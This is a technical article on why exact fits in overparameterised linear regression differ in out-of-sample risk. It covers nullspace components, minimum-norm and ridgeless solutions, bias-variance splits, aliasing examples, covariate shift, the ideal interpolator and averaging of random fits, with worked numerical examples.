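# Nullspace directions in overparameterised linear models: why exact fits with equal training error differ in out-of-sample risk

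## Linear regression with more features than samples

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of measured quantities, called features. The weights are called coefficients. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients from training samples, each of which pairs a list of features with a known answer, called its label. Textbooks mostly assume more samples than features. Least squares then gives a single set of coefficients, which minimises the sum of squared errors on the training samples.

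A linear model with more features than samples is overparameterised, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit every training label exactly. These vectors all have zero training error but can make very different predictions on new inputs. According to *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), the choice among them "can drastically affect generalization performance", where generalisation means accuracy on data outside the training set.

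### The model and its two errors

Let n be the number of training samples, d the number of features, and γ = d/n their ratio. Sample i has a feature vector xᵢ with d entries and a label yᵢ. Stacking the feature vectors as rows gives the n-by-d design matrix X, and stacking the labels gives the vector y. The usual assumption about where the labels come from is

y = Xθ* + ε.

Here θ* holds the true coefficients, which nobody observes, and ε holds the noise: n independent errors with mean zero and variance σ².

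A candidate vector θ predicts xᵀθ at an input x. Its training error is the mean squared error on the training samples, ‖y − Xθ‖²/n, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. An interpolant is a θ with Xθ = y, so its training error is zero. Because y includes ε, an interpolant fits both the signal and the noise in the labels. The true coefficients have training error ‖ε‖²/n, which is close to σ² when n is large, so they generally do not interpolate and fit the training data worse than any interpolant does.

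What matters in use is the error on a new input x from the same population, with a new label xᵀθ* + ε₀. Averaged over new inputs and new noise, the squared error of θ comes to σ² plus E[(xᵀ(θ − θ*))²]; the cross term vanishes because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the rest. No choice of θ can reduce the σ². The remainder is the excess risk:

R(θ) = E[(xᵀ(θ − θ*))²] = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*).

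Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, and Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, set out to calculate or bound this excess risk. The d-by-d matrix Σ is the feature covariance, equal to E[xxᵀ] when the features have mean zero. It determines how much an error in each direction adds to the excess risk. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.01, an error of 1 in the first coefficient adds 4 to the excess risk, and the same error in the second adds 0.01. Features are isotropic when Σ is the identity matrix. The excess risk is then the squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖², so errors of the same size add the same amount in every direction.

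### Nullspace and row space

The condition Xθ = y is a system of n equations in d unknowns. If X has full row rank, meaning that no training input is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every y, including random labels. This requirement is mild when d ≥ n, since it holds with probability one for inputs drawn independently from a nondegenerate Gaussian distribution (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, 2021).

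The difference v between any two interpolants satisfies Xv = 0. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the nullspace of X, and adding one of them to the coefficients changes no training prediction. Therefore, if θ is an interpolant and v is in the nullspace, X(θ + v) = y, and θ + v is also an interpolant. The nullspace has d − n dimensions, so the interpolants form a flat set of the same dimension, which is a copy of the nullspace shifted away from the origin. With 200 samples and 1,000 features, the set has 800 dimensions.

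The row space of X is the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, or Xᵀa in matrix form. It has n dimensions. The nullspace is perpendicular to the row space, because Xv = 0 means that xᵢᵀv = 0 for every i. Together they span the whole d-dimensional space, so every coefficient vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a nullspace part. Let Π be the projection matrix onto the nullspace, so that Πθ is the nullspace part of θ.

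The training labels depend on the true coefficients θ* only through Xθ*. Since XΠθ* = 0, changing the nullspace component Πθ* would not change the labels. In a lecture-notes column on least squares, Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica therefore call Πθ* the unidentifiable part of θ*. More careful fitting does not recover it, but more samples do, since each new input outside the current row space removes one dimension from the nullspace.

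The shape of the training error around its minimum also can't be used to predict which exact fit will have lower out-of-sample risk. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) points out that in a linear model the curvature of the loss is the same at every exact fit. For squared error, the matrix of second derivatives is 2XᵀX/n, which does not depend on θ.

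### One sample and two features

The smallest example has n = 1 and d = 2. The single training input is x = (1, 1) and its label is y = 2. A coefficient vector (θ₁, θ₂) fits exactly when θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, which is a line in the plane. The row space consists of the multiples of (1, 1), and the nullspace consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Every exact fit is therefore (1, 1) + t(1, −1) for some number t.

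| Exact fit | t | Prediction at the training input (1, 1) | Prediction at the new input (1, −1) | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (5, −3) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 34 |

At a general new input (a, b), the prediction is a + b + t(a − b). The fits agree wherever a = b, and their predictions differ more as the gap between a and b grows. If the population contained only inputs with two equal features, the three fits would be equally good on every future input. Their out-of-sample risk can differ only when new inputs vary in a direction in which the training inputs did not.

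Which fit is best depends on the true coefficients, which the sample does not determine. Suppose the features are isotropic and the label has no noise. If the true coefficients are (2, 0), the excess risks of the three fits, in the order of the table, are 2, 0 and 18. If the true coefficients are (5, −3), the excess risks are 32, 18 and 0, and the shortest vector has the highest risk. Both sets of true coefficients produce the same training label.

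### The minimum-norm interpolant

Something has to settle on one interpolant. It may be an explicit preference for small coefficients, an optimiser together with its starting point, or a prior belief about θ*; whatever it is, it is the selection rule. The most studied rule takes the interpolant with the smallest Euclidean length. When X has full row rank this minimum-norm interpolant has a closed form:

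X⁺y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The matrix X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which takes the place of the inverse that a non-square matrix lacks. The vector X⁺y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y fits the training data exactly, because multiplying it by X gives XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y. It is also Xᵀ times another vector, so it is a weighted sum of the training inputs. It therefore lies in the row space of X and has no nullspace component.

That second property makes it the shortest. Any other interpolant is X⁺y + v with v in the nullspace, and because v is perpendicular to X⁺y, Pythagoras' theorem gives

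‖X⁺y + v‖² = ‖X⁺y‖² + ‖v‖².

Any nonzero v increases the length. In the example, XXᵀ = 2, so X⁺y = (1, 1) · ½ · 2 = (1, 1), which is the top row of the table.

Mattsson and colleagues note that the nullspace part is commonly set to zero because the training data carry no information about it. This is a convention, and zero is as much a guess about Πθ* as any other value. It is a good guess when the true coefficients have a small nullspace component, or when Σ gives errors in the nullspace little weight in the out-of-sample risk.

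The same vector comes out of ridge regression, an older method that avoids the ambiguity by penalising length. Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xθ‖²/n + λ‖θ‖² for some λ > 0, and its solution is unique:

θ_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

The two expressions are equal because (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI). When d > n, we cannot set λ = 0 in the left-hand expression, because XᵀX is a d-by-d matrix of rank n and has no inverse. The right-hand expression uses XXᵀ, which is n-by-n and invertible, so it approaches Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the minimum-norm interpolant, as λ shrinks to 0. Hastie and colleagues therefore call this "ridgeless" least squares. In the two-feature example, both ridge coefficients equal 2/(2 + λ), which rises to 1 as λ falls to 0.

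### Why gradient descent from zero ends there

Few people who train large models compute a pseudoinverse. They run gradient descent, which starts from some coefficient vector and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For squared error, with step size s, the update is

θ ← θ + s Xᵀ(y − Xθ).

Gradient descent started at θ = 0 reaches the minimum-norm interpolant, even though its update rule has no term that penalises the length of θ. Each update is a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xθ) = r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ, where rᵢ is the current error on sample i. This is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the iterates stay in the row space of X. If the step size s is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, they converge to a vector that minimises the training error, which is an interpolant when X has full row rank. Two interpolants differ by a nullspace vector,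 and the only nullspace vector in the row space is zero. The row space therefore contains exactly one interpolant, the minimum-norm solution X⁺y.

In the example with s = ¼, the coefficients go from (0, 0) to (½, ½), (¾, ¾) and (⅞, ⅞), halving the remaining error at each step and converging to (1, 1). They never move along (1, −1), because the only training input has no component in that direction.

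Zhang and colleagues made the same argument for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one sample at a time. Each step adds a multiple of a single training input, so the sum of the steps stays in the row space. The argument depends on starting from zero, because any nullspace part of the starting weights remains in the final fit. It also depends on the form of the update. Adam, an optimiser widely used for neural networks, rescales each coordinate's step separately. Barzilai and Shamir cite results that in various regimes Adam reaches the interpolant whose largest coefficient is as small as possible, which generally differs from X⁺y.

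### How the question became prominent

For most of the history of statistics, statisticians took an exact fit to noisy data as a sign of a mistake. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes a popular textbook's claim that a model with zero training error is overfit and will usually predict poorly on new data.

Neural networks made that advice hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With data augmentation and weight decay switched off, it fitted the training labels perfectly and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the same network again fitted them perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing gives. A perfect training score therefore did not indicate how well the network would predict.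 When they corrupted only some of the labels, the network still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted.

Kernel machines, which are linear models over a very large, sometimes infinite, set of features, give clearer evidence that fitting noise exactly can do little harm. Belkin describes experiments in which kernel machines fitted randomly corrupted labels exactly. With one common kernel, the test error stayed very close to the lowest that any classifier could reach, even when 80% of the labels were randomised. These machines are minimum-norm interpolants in their feature space. Zhang and colleagues computed such a fit for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by solving XXᵀα = y and setting θ = Xᵀα. The test error was 1.2% with no preprocessing and no penalty.

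The puzzle arises not only in neural networks but also in linear regression, where mathematicians can work it out in full because the fit has a formula. According to Dar and colleagues, even the overparameterised linear model had no good explanation until 2019, when several groups derived precise expressions for the test error of the minimum-norm fit, including its peak near d = n. They now consider the core results for linear models well developed. They also warn against crediting interpolation itself for good generalisation, since it is easy to find exact fits that generalise poorly, and the minimum-norm fit fails badly on some kinds of data.

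In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a related objection, that many explanations treat a small norm as a kind of simplicity and then assume without argument that simpler fits predict better. Classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but they know of no such theorem for single models. The two-feature example supports their objection, since the minimum-norm fit does worst when the true coefficients are (5, −3). Theorems for linear regression do tie the minimum-norm fit to low excess risk, but they need assumptions about Σ and θ* that account for much of the result.

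Hastie and colleagues directly link the linear results to neural networks in one case. When training barely moves a network's weights from their starting values, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its derivatives with respect to those weights. Otherwise, a network learns its features during training, whereas linear theory treats them as fixed. Dar and colleagues do not treat the pretraining of large language models as a standard case, because it often passes over the data only once or a few times and need not bring the training loss near zero.

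## How the nullspace part of a fit enters the test error

An interpolant can be written as X⁺y + v, with v in the nullspace of X, which gives an exact formula for its distance from the true coefficients. The formula holds whenever X has full row rank, with no other assumptions about the inputs or the noise.

### Fitted noise, added component and missing signal

Substituting y = Xθ* + ε into the minimum-norm interpolant gives X⁺y = X⁺Xθ* + X⁺ε. The matrix X⁺X is the projection onto the row space, so X⁺Xθ* = θ* − Πθ*. In other words, the minimum-norm fit keeps the row-space part of the true coefficients and loses the nullspace part. Adding v and subtracting θ* leaves the error of a general interpolant θ:

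θ − θ* = X⁺ε + v − Πθ*.

Its excess risk is the squared length of this vector, measured by Σ:

R(θ) = (X⁺ε + v − Πθ*)ᵀ Σ (X⁺ε + v − Πθ*).

The fitted noise, X⁺ε, is the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the noise at the training inputs. It lies in the row space and is part of every interpolant. The added nullspace component, v, is the only part of the error that the selection rule controls. The missing signal, Πθ*, is the unidentifiable part of the true coefficients.

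For isotropic features the risk simplifies, because the fitted noise is perpendicular to both other vectors, which lie in the nullspace:

R(θ) = ‖X⁺ε‖² + ‖v − Πθ*‖².

Mattsson and colleagues prove this for the minimum-norm fit, where v = 0 and the second term is ‖Πθ*‖². The first term is the same for every interpolant, so two exact fits can differ in risk only through the distance between v and Πθ*. In the two-feature example with true coefficients (2, 0), Πθ* = (1, −1) and the fit (5, −3) has v = (4, −4). The difference is (3, −3), and its squared norm is the fit's excess risk of 18.

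Adding a nullspace vector v to the minimum-norm fit changes the isotropic risk by ‖v‖² − 2vᵀθ*. A short enough v that points towards the true coefficients θ* therefore lowers the risk. Any v more than twice as long as Πθ*, the projection of θ* onto the nullspace, raises it, whatever the direction of v. Setting v = Πθ* would remove the nullspace part of the error, but that requires knowing θ*.

Penalising the length of the coefficient vector does not recover the missing signal either. Mattsson and colleagues point out that ridge regression solutions lie in the row space for every λ, so the squared distance from a solution to θ* is at least ‖Πθ*‖². In a simulation with 1,000 isotropic features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, they tuned λ using the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice. With few samples, even this fit was not significantly better than the minimum-norm fit, because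 missing signal made up most of the error.

### Cross terms when features have unequal variances

For a general Σ, write a = X⁺ε for the fitted noise and w = v − Πθ* for the net error in the nullspace. Then

R(θ) = aᵀΣa + wᵀΣw + 2aᵀΣw.

The vectors a and w are still perpendicular, but this does not make aᵀΣw zero. The cross term 2aᵀΣw is twice the average, over new inputs x, of the product (xᵀa)(xᵀw). It is negative when the prediction errors xᵀa and xᵀw tend to have opposite signs, and a nullspace component can then cancel part of the error from fitted noise.

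The two-feature example shows this with a different Σ. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, the true coefficients are (1, 1), and the noise at the single training input (1, 1) is 2. The label is then 4, and the minimum-norm fit is (2, 2). Its coefficient error is (1, 1), so its risk is 4 + 1 = 5. The missing signal is zero, so with isotropic features no other interpolant could have lower risk. But the fit (1.4, 2.6) also matches the label, and its error of (0.4, 1.6) gives a risk of 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. The risk is lower because this fit has less error on the high-variance feature and more on the low-variance one. With isotropic features, switching to this fit would raise the risk from 2 to 2.72.

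If v does not depend on the noise, the cross term averages to zero over the noise because ε has mean zero. The average of aᵀΣa is then the contribution of fitted noise to the test error, and wᵀΣw is the contribution of the nullspace error. If the selection rule uses the noisy labels to choose v, the cross term can remain.

Expanding wᵀΣw gives another cross term, −2vᵀΣΠθ*. It measures how much the added component makes up for the missing signal on new inputs, and it is present even when the features are isotropic.

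### Bias and variance of the minimum-norm fit

Suppose the training inputs are fixed and only the noise varies between draws. The bias (strictly, a squared bias) is then the excess risk of the average fit, and the variance is the expected increase in excess risk from a single fit's deviation from that average. Hastie and colleagues give expressions for both for the minimum-norm interpolant in a lemma that follows from the error formula with v = 0.

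The noise averages to zero, so the average fit is θ* − Πθ*. Its error is −Πθ*, which gives

bias = θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*.

Each fit deviates from the average by X⁺ε. The covariance matrix of X⁺ε is σ²X⁺(X⁺)ᵀ, which equals σ²(XᵀX)⁺. In terms of the sample covariance Σ̂ = XᵀX/n, this is σ²Σ̂⁺/n. Weighting it by Σ and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, gives

variance = (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

In the minimum-norm fit, the nullspace of X causes only bias. The variance comes from the row space, and it is large when some non-zero singular values of X are small.

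The singular value decomposition shows why. It writes X as a sum of terms sᵢuᵢwᵢᵀ, where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of labels, the wᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the row space, and the singular value sᵢ > 0 measures how strongly the training inputs vary along wᵢ. The fitted noise is then

X⁺ε = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀε / sᵢ) wᵢ,

where Σᵢ denotes a sum over i. For isotropic features its expected squared length is σ² times the sum of 1/sᵢ². A direction with singular value 10 contributes 0.01σ², while one with singular value 0.1 contributes 100σ². Nullspace directions have singular value zero, and the pseudoinverse sets their coefficients to zero instead of dividing by zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction: the pseudoinverse ignores the zero eigenvalues of Σ̂, while the non-zero ones determine the variance.

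Two small designs with the same nullspace separate the effects. Let d = 3, let the features be isotropic, and compare two pairs of training inputs:

| Training inputs | Nullspace | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | multiples of (0, 0, 1) | square of the third true coefficient | 2σ² |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) | multiples of (0, 0, 1) | square of the third true coefficient | 201σ² |

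In the second design, the two inputs differ by only 0.1 in one feature, so the fit multiplies any difference between their noise values by 10. The nullspace and the bias are the same in both rows, but the variance is about a hundred times larger in the second.

Mattsson and colleagues saw the same effect at full scale when they compared independently drawn Gaussian inputs with mutually perpendicular ones. For a given n below d, both designs have a nullspace of d − n dimensions. The noise part of the error grew with n in both, but far less when the inputs were perpendicular. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) likewise attributes the error peak of linear models to small eigenvalues, and finds that the peak comes solely from fitting noise in the labels.

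### When the nullspace does add variance

The nullspace part of a fit adds variance when the selection rule makes it random. In the two-feature example, a rule that always uses the first feature alone returns the fit (y, 0) at the training input (1, 1). This is the minimum-norm fit (y/2, y/2) plus the nullspace vector v = (y/2)(1, −1). Because v depends on y, it also contains label noise. With isotropic features, the variance is σ², compared with σ²/2 for the minimum-norm fit, and the additional σ²/2 comes from v.

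Gradient descent started at θ₀ ends at X⁺y + Πθ₀, so the starting weights determine the nullspace part of the fit. With a fixed θ₀, the nullspace error becomes Π(θ₀ − θ*), which changes the bias but not the variance. If the entries of θ₀ are instead drawn independently with mean zero and variance τ², they add τ²Tr(ΠΣ) to the risk on average, which is τ²(d − n) for isotropic features.

*Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) does a related calculation for a random vector of fixed length r. With n samples and d features, removing the vector's row-space part leaves an expected squared length of (1 − n/d)r². For 200 samples and 1,000 features, four-fifths of the squared length of a random disturbance therefore remains in the fit on average, without changing any training prediction. In the paper's Gaussian model, when n and d are both large,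 the expected error grows with the squared distance from the minimum-norm fit.

Chatterji and Long (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, study networks that multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, and so remain linear models. They show that the row-space part of any exact fit from such a network equals the minimum-norm interpolant. In simulations with three layers and 100 training points, large random initial weights raised the excess risk, and the increase came from the part of the fit outside the row space.

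Chatterji and Long count the nullspace part as bias and conclude that depth leaves the variance unchanged. But their variance term includes only the fitted noise X⁺ε. The network's later layers are trained on noisy labels and multiply the nullspace component of the first layer's initialisation, so the final nullspace component v can depend on the noise. A strict bias-variance split would then count some of the error from v as variance.

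Authors also disagree about what to average over. The formulas above treat the training inputs as fixed. *Batches Stabilize the Minimum Norm Risk in High Dimensional Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2023) notes that the split no longer holds in this form when the inputs are also random, because the "bias" part varies with X. Dar and colleagues average over the inputs, and their variance includes a term for the fluctuation of the row-space projection.

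For isotropic Gaussian features, the average of Π is (1 − n/d) times the identity, so the difference between the two conventions is easy to calculate. Take 200 samples, 1,000 features and true coefficients of length 1. The missing signal adds 0.8 to the risk on average, and all of this counts as bias when the inputs are held fixed. When the bias is computed by averaging over inputs as well, it is 0.8² = 0.64, and the remaining 0.16 counts as variance. The total risk is the same either way, but bias curves from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers use the same convention.

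### Waves that agree at every training point

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, give an example in which the nullspace vectors are easy to write down. The input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the features are the waves

f_k(x) = e^(2πikx), for k = 0, 1, …, d − 1,

where i is the imaginary unit and the frequency k is the number of full cycles between 0 and 1. The waves are complex-valued, which keeps the algebra short, and squared lengths use absolute values. If new inputs are uniform on the interval, the waves are orthonormal: the average product of one wave with the complex conjugate of another is 0, and the average squared size of each is 1. Taking Σ as the matrix of these average products, Σ is the identity and the features are isotropic.

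Let the training inputs be the n evenly spaced points 0, 1/n, …, (n − 1)/n. At the point j/n,

f_{k+n}(j/n) = e^(2πikj/n) · e^(2πij) = f_k(j/n),

because e^(2πij) = 1 for every whole number j. The waves with frequencies k and k + n therefore agree at every training input, and engineers call them aliases of each other. (A fan can seem to stand still under a strobe light for the same reason.) Two columns of X are identical, so the coefficient vector with 1 at frequency k, −1 at frequency k + n and 0 elsewhere lies in the nullspace.

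Let d = mn for a whole number m, so each wave belongs to a group of m aliases. With n = 10 and m = 4, frequencies 3, 13, 23 and 33 form one group. Suppose the true function is the wave with frequency 3 and the labels have no noise. A combination of these four waves fits all ten labels exactly whenever its coefficients add up to 1.

| Exact fit | Coefficients at frequencies 3, 13, 23 and 33 | Squared length | Excess risk |
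|---|---|---|---|
| Right frequency alone | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum-norm fit | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One wrong frequency alone | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right frequency plus 3 times a nullspace vector | 4, −3, 0, 0 | 25 | 18 |

All four fits have zero training error. A model that predicts zero everywhere has an excess risk of 1, so the minimum-norm fit is only a little better than no fit, and a fit that uses a single wrong frequency has twice the excess risk of predicting zero. The fits in the first and third rows have the same length, so comparing lengths can't distinguish the right frequency from the wrong one. The last row isn't an upper limit, since multiplying the nullspace vector by 30 instead of 3 would raise the risk to 1,800.

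The minimum-norm fit's error of 0.75 is entirely due to missing signal. Its coefficient at the true frequency is too small by ¾, which adds 0.5625, and the three false frequencies add 3 × (¼)² = 0.1875. Muthukumar and colleagues describe this as signal "bleeding" out of the true feature and contaminating its aliases. They note that this contamination is mathematically a kind of variance but behaves like bias, because it occurs even when the labels have no noise. For general m the total error is 1 − 1/m, which approaches the risk of predicting zero as the number of features grows.

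Noise divides among the aliases in the same way, which reduces its contribution to the risk. Every singular value of this design equals √d, so the fitted noise adds σ²n/d = σ²/m to the expected risk. With m = 1 there is only one exact fit, and its expected risk is σ². With m = 4 the minimum-norm fit has an expected risk of 0.75 + σ²/4, which is lower only if σ² > 1, that is, if the noise is stronger than the signal. The minimum-norm rule does not distinguish signal from noise, so it shrinks both.

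The argument also works without complex numbers. Dar and colleagues work through a version with real cosines, in which the minimum-norm fit again gives every alias equal weight. The inputs need not be evenly spaced, although the aliases are then only approximate. Muthukumar and colleagues also fitted 5,000 samples with 30,000 independent Gaussian features, of which only the first 500 had non-zero true coefficients. The minimum-norm fit shrank those 500 coefficients and spread small false coefficients over the rest. By symmetry, the fit in such a design keeps on average n/d of each true coefficient, which is one-sixth here.

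### New inputs with a different covariance

Up to this point, new inputs have come from the same population as the training inputs. If they come from another population with covariance Σ_new, and the true coefficients stay the same, the error vector X⁺ε + v − Πθ* does not change. Only the matrix that measures it does:

R_new(θ) = (X⁺ε + v − Πθ*)ᵀ Σ_new (X⁺ε + v − Πθ*).

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) derives this form for the minimum-norm fit, with extra terms for when the true coefficients also change.

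The last row of the table shows how much the test error from one v can vary with where the new inputs fall. The error is 3f₃(x) − 3f₁₃(x), and its squared size is 18 − 18 cos(20πx). Averaged over uniform inputs, this is 18, the value in the table. If every new input falls on one of the ten training points, the cosine is always 1 and the average is 0. If every new input falls halfway between two neighbouring training points, the cosine is always −1 and the average is 36. The fit and its training error are the same in all three cases.

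The minimum-norm fit has v = 0, but its error still includes the missing signal and the fitted noise. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) reports simulations that kept the training covariance fixed and varied the test covariance. The excess risk of the minimum-norm fit rose as the test inputs gained variance in directions where the training population had little.

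A change of population can also lower the test error. Mallinar and colleagues tested minimum-norm fits on altered photographs and found that blurring the test images lowered the error, while adding noise raised it. Blurring removes fine detail, so the images vary less in some directions, and errors in the corresponding coefficients add less to the test error.

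## Theory of the best, worst and typical exact fit

Exact fits to the same training data can have arbitrarily high out-of-sample risk. To see this, start from any interpolant θ and add t times a nullspace vector v. The training error stays at zero, and the excess risk is a quadratic in t:

R(θ + tv) = R(θ) + 2t vᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + t² vᵀΣv.

The number vᵀΣv is the average of (xᵀv)² over new inputs. Whenever new inputs vary along v, this number is positive and the excess risk grows without bound as t increases, so there is no worst interpolant, even when the labels have no noise.

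Limiting the length of the coefficient vector makes the worst-case excess risk finite. Suppose the features are isotropic, the labels have no noise, and only interpolants no longer than θ* are allowed. The best interpolant is θ*, with zero excess risk. The worst has the same row-space part as θ* and the opposite nullspace part, so its coefficient error is −2Πθ* and its excess risk is 4‖Πθ*‖². With 200 Gaussian samples, 1,000 features and true coefficients of length 1, the worst-case excess risk averages 3.2, compared with 0.8 for the minimum-norm fit and 1 for a model that predicts zero everywhere.

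### The ideal interpolator and the price of interpolation

When the labels are noisy, every interpolant has some excess risk. Muthukumar and colleagues worked out the lowest possible value and call the fit that attains it the ideal interpolator.

An interpolant satisfies Xθ = Xθ* + ε, which is the same as X(θ − θ*) = ε. Assume that Σ is invertible, and let u = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ*), where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The excess risk is then ‖u‖², and the condition for an exact fit becomes XΣ^(−1/2)u = ε. The task is to find the shortest u that solves these equations. This is the minimum-norm problem again, with XΣ^(−1/2) in place of X and the noise in place of the labels. Its solution, converted back to coefficients, is

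θ_ideal = θ* + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹ε,

and its excess risk is

R(θ_ideal) = εᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹ε.

One such fit is (1.4, 2.6) in the earlier two-feature example with variances 4 and 1. There XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ = ¼ + 1 = 1.25 and the noise is 2, so the lowest excess risk an exact fit can have is 4/1.25 = 3.2, which this fit attains.

Muthukumar and colleagues call this minimum the fundamental price of interpolation. It depends on the noise, the training inputs and Σ, but not on the true coefficients. For Gaussian features with mean zero, the rows of XΣ^(−1/2) are isotropic for any Σ, so the average of (XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity divided by d − n − 1, by a standard result on random matrices. The expected minimum is therefore σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d > n + 1.

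| Samples n | Features d | Expected price, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

The third and fourth rows have the same ratio of features to samples, and ten times as much data does not reduce the excess risk from fitting noise. For a fixed ratio γ = d/n, this excess risk approaches σ²/(γ − 1) as n grows. It vanishes only if d grows faster than n. With d = n², for example, it is roughly σ²/n.

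Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the smallest excess risk of any exact fit is also of order σ²n/d, with high probability, for non-Gaussian features, provided the rescaled features are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For bounded features such as waves, where the entries of one input depend on each other, they prove only a lower bound, of order σ²n/(d ln n). At a fixed ratio n/d, the smallest excess risk therefore cannot vanish in the first case, but it could decline as fast as 1/ln n in the second.

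Nobody can compute the ideal interpolator from training data, because its formula includes ε, and separating ε from the labels requires θ*. Anyone who knew θ* could use it directly and have no excess risk. The result is useful as a lower bound on risk, since no norm, optimiser or prior can give an exact fit with lower risk. In the example with four aliased waves, the ideal fit keeps a coefficient of 1 on the true frequency and spreads only the noise over the aliases. Its expected risk is σ²/4, which is 0.75 less than that of the minimum-norm fit.

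### Regression fits drawn at random

In regression, the risk of a typical interpolant is defined only after choosing a probability distribution over the interpolants. No uniform distribution exists, because the interpolants form a flat set that extends to infinity. A distribution concentrated near X⁺y puts the typical fit close to the minimum-norm fit, and widening the distribution can make the typical risk arbitrarily large.

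Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to choose among the exact fits. Suppose the true coefficients θ* are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance τ², and the labels have no noise. The training data determine the row-space part of θ* exactly and give no information about the nullspace part, which keeps its original distribution. The distribution of θ* given the data, called the posterior, is X⁺y plus a Gaussian vector in the nullspace with variance τ² in each direction. The posterior mean is X⁺y, the minimum-norm fit.

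With isotropic features, the posterior mean misses Πθ* entirely and has expected excess risk τ²(d − n). A random draw from the posterior is X⁺y + v, where v has the same distribution as Πθ* and is independent of it. Their variances add, so the expected excess risk is

E‖v − Πθ*‖² = 2τ²(d − n),

which is twice that of the posterior mean. With 200 samples, 1,000 features and τ² = 1/1,000, the posterior mean has an expected excess risk of 0.8 and a posterior draw has 1.6. Predicting zero everywhere would give 1. A draw from exactly the right posterior matches all 200 labels and still predicts worse on average than a model that ignores the data. The same happens whenever n is less than d/2.

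The factor of two also holds outside regression. *Extending Model-x Framework to Missing Data* (2022) gives a short general proof. Given the data, the truth and a posterior draw are independent with the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the conditional variance. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) uses the same identity to study the recovery of a hidden matching. The identity requires the right prior. If someone samples the nullspace part with variance s² instead of τ², the expected excess risk becomes (τ² + s²)(d − n), which is lowest at s = 0.

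With label noise, the correct posterior no longer consists of interpolants. Its mean is the ridge regression solution with λ = σ²/(nτ²), which leaves some training error.

Ordinary training also produces random interpolants. If gradient descent starts from a draw from the prior above, it keeps the nullspace part of that draw, and the final fit is an exact posterior draw. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) attributes this result to Matthews and colleagues. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) describes the distribution of fits from many random starts. Gradient descent takes each start to the nearest interpolant, so among all distributions on interpolants, the trained fits follow the one closest to the starting distribution in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move.

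### What averaging removes

The average of several interpolants is also an interpolant, because each one predicts y on the training inputs and so does their average. If M fits have nullspace parts v₁, …, v_M, the average has nullspace part (v₁ + … + v_M)/M. When these parts are independent with mean zero, they partly cancel, and the variance in each direction falls from τ² to τ²/M. For posterior draws, the expected excess risk of the average is

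τ²(d − n)(1 + 1/M).

In the example with 200 samples, the risk of the averaged fit is 1.6 for one fit, 1.2 for two, 1.0 for four and 0.88 for ten. As more fits are averaged, it approaches 0.8, the risk of the minimum-norm fit. Averaging many models trained from random starts therefore approximates X⁺y, which can be computed directly.

Averaging exact fits can't remove an error they all share. Every interpolant contains the same fitted noise X⁺ε, and if the nullspace parts average to zero, the averaged fit also lacks Πθ*. If the starting points are centred on a vector μ instead of zero, the fits average to X⁺y + Πμ, which may be better or worse than X⁺y depending on how close Πμ is to Πθ*.

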